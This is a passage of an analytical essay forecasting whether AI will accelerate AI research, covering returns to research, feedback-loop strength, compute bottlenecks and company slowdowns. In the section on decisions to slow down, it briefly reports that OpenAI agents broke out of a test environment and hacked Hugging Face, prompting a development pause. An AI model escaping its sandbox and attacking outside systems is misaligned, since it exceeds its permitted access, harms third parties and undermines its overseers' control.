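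The table's figures depend on AI shortening the Run phase, but researchers may spend much of that phase waiting for chips to finish a calculation. If 20 of its 25 days are waiting, and AI speeds up the other 80 days of work in the project tenfold, the project takes 28 days instead of 100. That is 3.6 times as fast, and more AI labour could not make it more than five times as fast, because the 20 days of waiting would remain. Researchers can start other projects while they wait, which raises the laboratory's total output as long as it has spare chips.

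Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code gives some idea of how strict such limits are. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, as a reader of Kwa's analysis pointed out. Since the amount rose eightfold, either Anthropic's staff are doing less other work per line, or AI has sped up that work too, or much of the new code adds little. In the first two cases, the limit is less strict than the table suggests.

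Unautomated work poses little threat to a yes answer under the speed-up reading, because a project that runs 1.6 times as fast has still sped up. It does not directly threaten a yes under the whole-project reading, because an agent that has to wait a week for chips can still finish the project.

### Returns to research

Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Whether AI research could still speed itself up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency doubles when a laboratory can train an equally capable model with half as much computing power.

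In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. The next doubling needs more work than the last, but more AI labour is available to do it. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take these times:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Progress |
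|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | Slows down |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Stays steady |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | Speeds up |

So progress speeds up by itself only if r is greater than 1. The threshold would be lower if better software made the AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, and higher if they also needed more chips for their experiments.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put r at about 1. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, judging by the growth in the laboratories' staff and in the supply of AI chips. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

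That puts r at the threshold, so a modest error in either growth rate would change the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of efficiency growth. The last column shows r for each estimate, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.8 |
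| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole training process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole training process | 2.1 |

Outsiders know even less about research effort. Laboratories publish how many staff they have, but not how many are researchers or how much they spend on running agents for research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents have raised the growth of research effort from threefold to fivefold a year, and efficiency still triples each year, r falls to ln(3)/ln(5) ≈ 0.7.

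The method also assumes that both growth rates have been steady, which would no longer hold once AI began to speed up research substantially. An r estimated from the past may therefore be a poor guide to the forecast period.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

People still direct AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the present mixture of human and AI work feeds back strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Their condition is that the strength of the loop must exceed 1, where

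strength = r × p × c.

Here p is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The last factor, c, is the number of points a model gains when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms. The estimate for c is 6.5. With r equal to 1, p must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

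To estimate p, they took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 and assumed that there had been none in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Sonnet 3.7, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.57.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it is getting stronger and could soon be. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. The estimate is also rough because the staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and because uplift on a person's tasks is usually larger than the gain in research as a whole. The result also depends on r. If r were 2.1, the strength would be about 1.2, which would reverse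 the conclusion, and if r were 0.4, it would be about 0.2.

Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which published its assessment of Anthropic seven weeks later. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This is compatible with Cunningham's paper, because his condition concerns what would happen if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips, and it kept adding both throughout that year. In the simple series used earlier for Naam's argument, a loop with a strength of 0.57 eventually multiplies progress by 1/(1 − 0.57) ≈ 2.3. AI could therefore double a company's pace even if the loop would die down without more people and chips.

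The later staff polls suggest that the loop is closer to the threshold, but even the reported twelvefold productivity gain would probably fall short over the whole period since February 2025. If that gain were real and applied to research as a whole, it would meet the 15% condition only if models had gained no more than about 16 points in that time. Opus 4.8 had already gained that many, and Anthropic's best internal models are stronger.

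The most recent step could meet the condition or miss it. In emoji votes on Slack, staff reported twice as much uplift from the newest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would meet the condition if the newer model were less than 4.5 points ahead, which is about three months of recent progress. Emoji votes are much too weak as evidence to settle the question.

METR thinks there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, because it saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. It did find them in an earlier experiment, which Cunningham and three colleagues published in July 2026. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. METR estimated from interviews with human contributors that people could keep finding improvements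 for about $2,500 in labour per 1%. The agents' result came from one run, and newer models may get further before they stall.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how a loop could pass the threshold for a while and then stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it infinitely efficient cuts it by only 50%. Progress speeds up at first, then stalls as the other process comes to account for nearly all the cost. Some processes also have a maximum efficiency. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

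The forecast could come true on any of its readings even if the loop never sustains itself. A stall matters somewhat more for the speed-up reading, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not yet shown that AI has measurably sped up their progress, and a brief speed-up would be easy to miss. The greater risk to the whole-project reading is that AI keeps improving quickly at work a computer can check but slowly at research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

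### The dispute over experiment compute

A laboratory with millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas. OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If AI labour becomes abundant while computing power for experiments stays scarce, much of that labour may be wasted.

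How much a shortage of computing power would hold progress back depends on how well research labour can replace it. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as much research labour with the same chips, and that labour and chips were equally important at the start. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, output would stay the same. If labour can fully replace chips, output would rise to 5.5 times its original level (the average of 10 and 1). Under a common intermediate assumption, it would rise to about 3.2 times (√10). Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative price of researchers and chips to estimate which case is closest to reality, but their results were inconclusive.

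People who expect labour to replace chips argue that better researchers choose better experiments and run them on smaller models. TasteVal's best model supports this argument, as it matched the human experts' results with less than half the computing power. But each attempt used a single chip, so the test can't show whether small experiments are enough to find improvements for a frontier model.

There is some evidence that they are not. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency of pretraining had improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at frontier scale. Some methods therefore pay off mainly in large training runs, and researchers who test only small models could miss them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

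capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is software efficiency, T is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A any further achieves nothing until the laboratory gets more computing power.

They also give a reason to doubt that this limit is permanent. Laboratories may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. A laboratory that could not get more chips would look harder for methods that work in small runs, as academic groups do now. This argument is reasonable, but no frontier laboratory has been short of chips for long enough to test it.

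The laboratories could learn a lot from cheap surveys. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. An experiment that randomly gave teams different amounts of each would be more convincing but also more expensive.

### Whether growth in computing power will slow

In the most pessimistic arguments, the number of chips stays fixed, which is unlikely before mid-2029. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If that continued from October 2026 to June 2029, capacity would grow about 24-fold. Better AI also brings the laboratories revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to improve AI further.

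Growth at that rate may not last. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Electricity and capital could also run short. Basil Halperin, an economist on the paper, is developing an argument that the wider economy may not grow fast enough to pay for continued increases in AI research.

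Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos owed much of its lead to an unusually large training run. If he is right, Anthropic can repeat that jump only by getting another unusually large amount of computing power, and progress would depend more on chips than METR thinks.

An early-2026 forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computing power. A laboratory that spends 1 unit out of 100 on reinforcement learning can increase that unit tenfold and raise its total spending to only 109. A second tenfold increase brings the total to 199, and a third to 1,099. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. METR found no such slowdown at Anthropic up to October 2026, but the prediction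 also covers 2027.

Data could also run short. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress attributed to algorithms comes from better data. A lab can get much of the benefit of filtering its pretraining data only once. But it can keep producing new tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI can help write them, so a data shortage looks easier to overcome than a chip shortage.

METR looked for all of these limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. thezvi quotes METR's warning that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and that it is not confident in its current assessment. The redacted report doesn't show which bottleneck caused METR the most trouble.

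The finding makes a sudden halt at Anthropic in 2027 less likely. But it covers less than half of the forecast period, and a bottleneck could still slow progress without stopping it. The finding also applies only to Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have quite different supplies of chips and data.

Scarce computing power is a bigger threat to the speed-up reading than unautomated work or a weak feedback loop. If a shortage of chips limits progress, a laboratory could double its research labour and barely improve its models any faster. The whole-project reading is less exposed because agents could still carry out complete projects. However, the laboratory could run fewer of these projects, and slower growth in training runs might delay the models capable of completing them.

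### Decisions to slow down

Companies can also choose to slow down. In mid-2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

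OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason besides the hack. Early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. OpenAI took the narrower step of stopping only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, as Engadget's *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* explains.

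On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it that month, with stronger safeguards, and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A two-week pause takes up about 1.5% of the forecast period, so such pauses would have to become much longer or more frequent to affect the forecast.

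A partial pause may slow research even less than its length suggests, because a laboratory can use the idle chips for other work. If it takes 100 units of computing power away from a restricted model and gives 80 of them to other models, most of its research continues. Its staff may also learn things from the other models that later help with the restricted one. The pause reduces the danger from one model while the company improves its security, which was OpenAI's stated purpose, but it does little to slow the company's overall progress.

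Limits on how a laboratory uses a model can affect the loop more than limits on training it. A new model can help build its successor only once researchers start working with it, and Anthropic's 14-day wait directly delays that. Anthropic has also decided to delay its next model, but its researchers still have its current models to help them.

In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, KSL reports, so for now a slowdown in the United States depends mainly on the companies themselves.

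Amodei published his call for a joint slowdown while METR was still collecting the data that showed Anthropic's doubled pace. That is not necessarily hypocritical, since a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to pass it. But a call achieves little until someone acts on it. METR thinks that development could by default get even faster, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat.

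OpenAI's leaders have also argued for restraint. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. On the same day, OpenAI wrote that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, despite the benefits of automated research. It said the decision must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices. The company has kept its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, which could slip by about a year and still fall before mid-2029, but the slowest of the three laboratories may have far less room for delay.

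A long slowdown would therefore threaten the whole-project reading most, because that reading depends on models that don't exist yet. It could also keep OpenAI and Google DeepMind from meeting the speed-up reading, although it could not undo progress that AI has already sped up at Anthropic. What the slowdown restricts matters as much as how long it lasts. Laboratories could still build agents that do whole projects under supervision if governments or companies stopped only the full automation of AI research, but the whole-project reading would probably fail if they kept the newest models out of AI research for a year or more.
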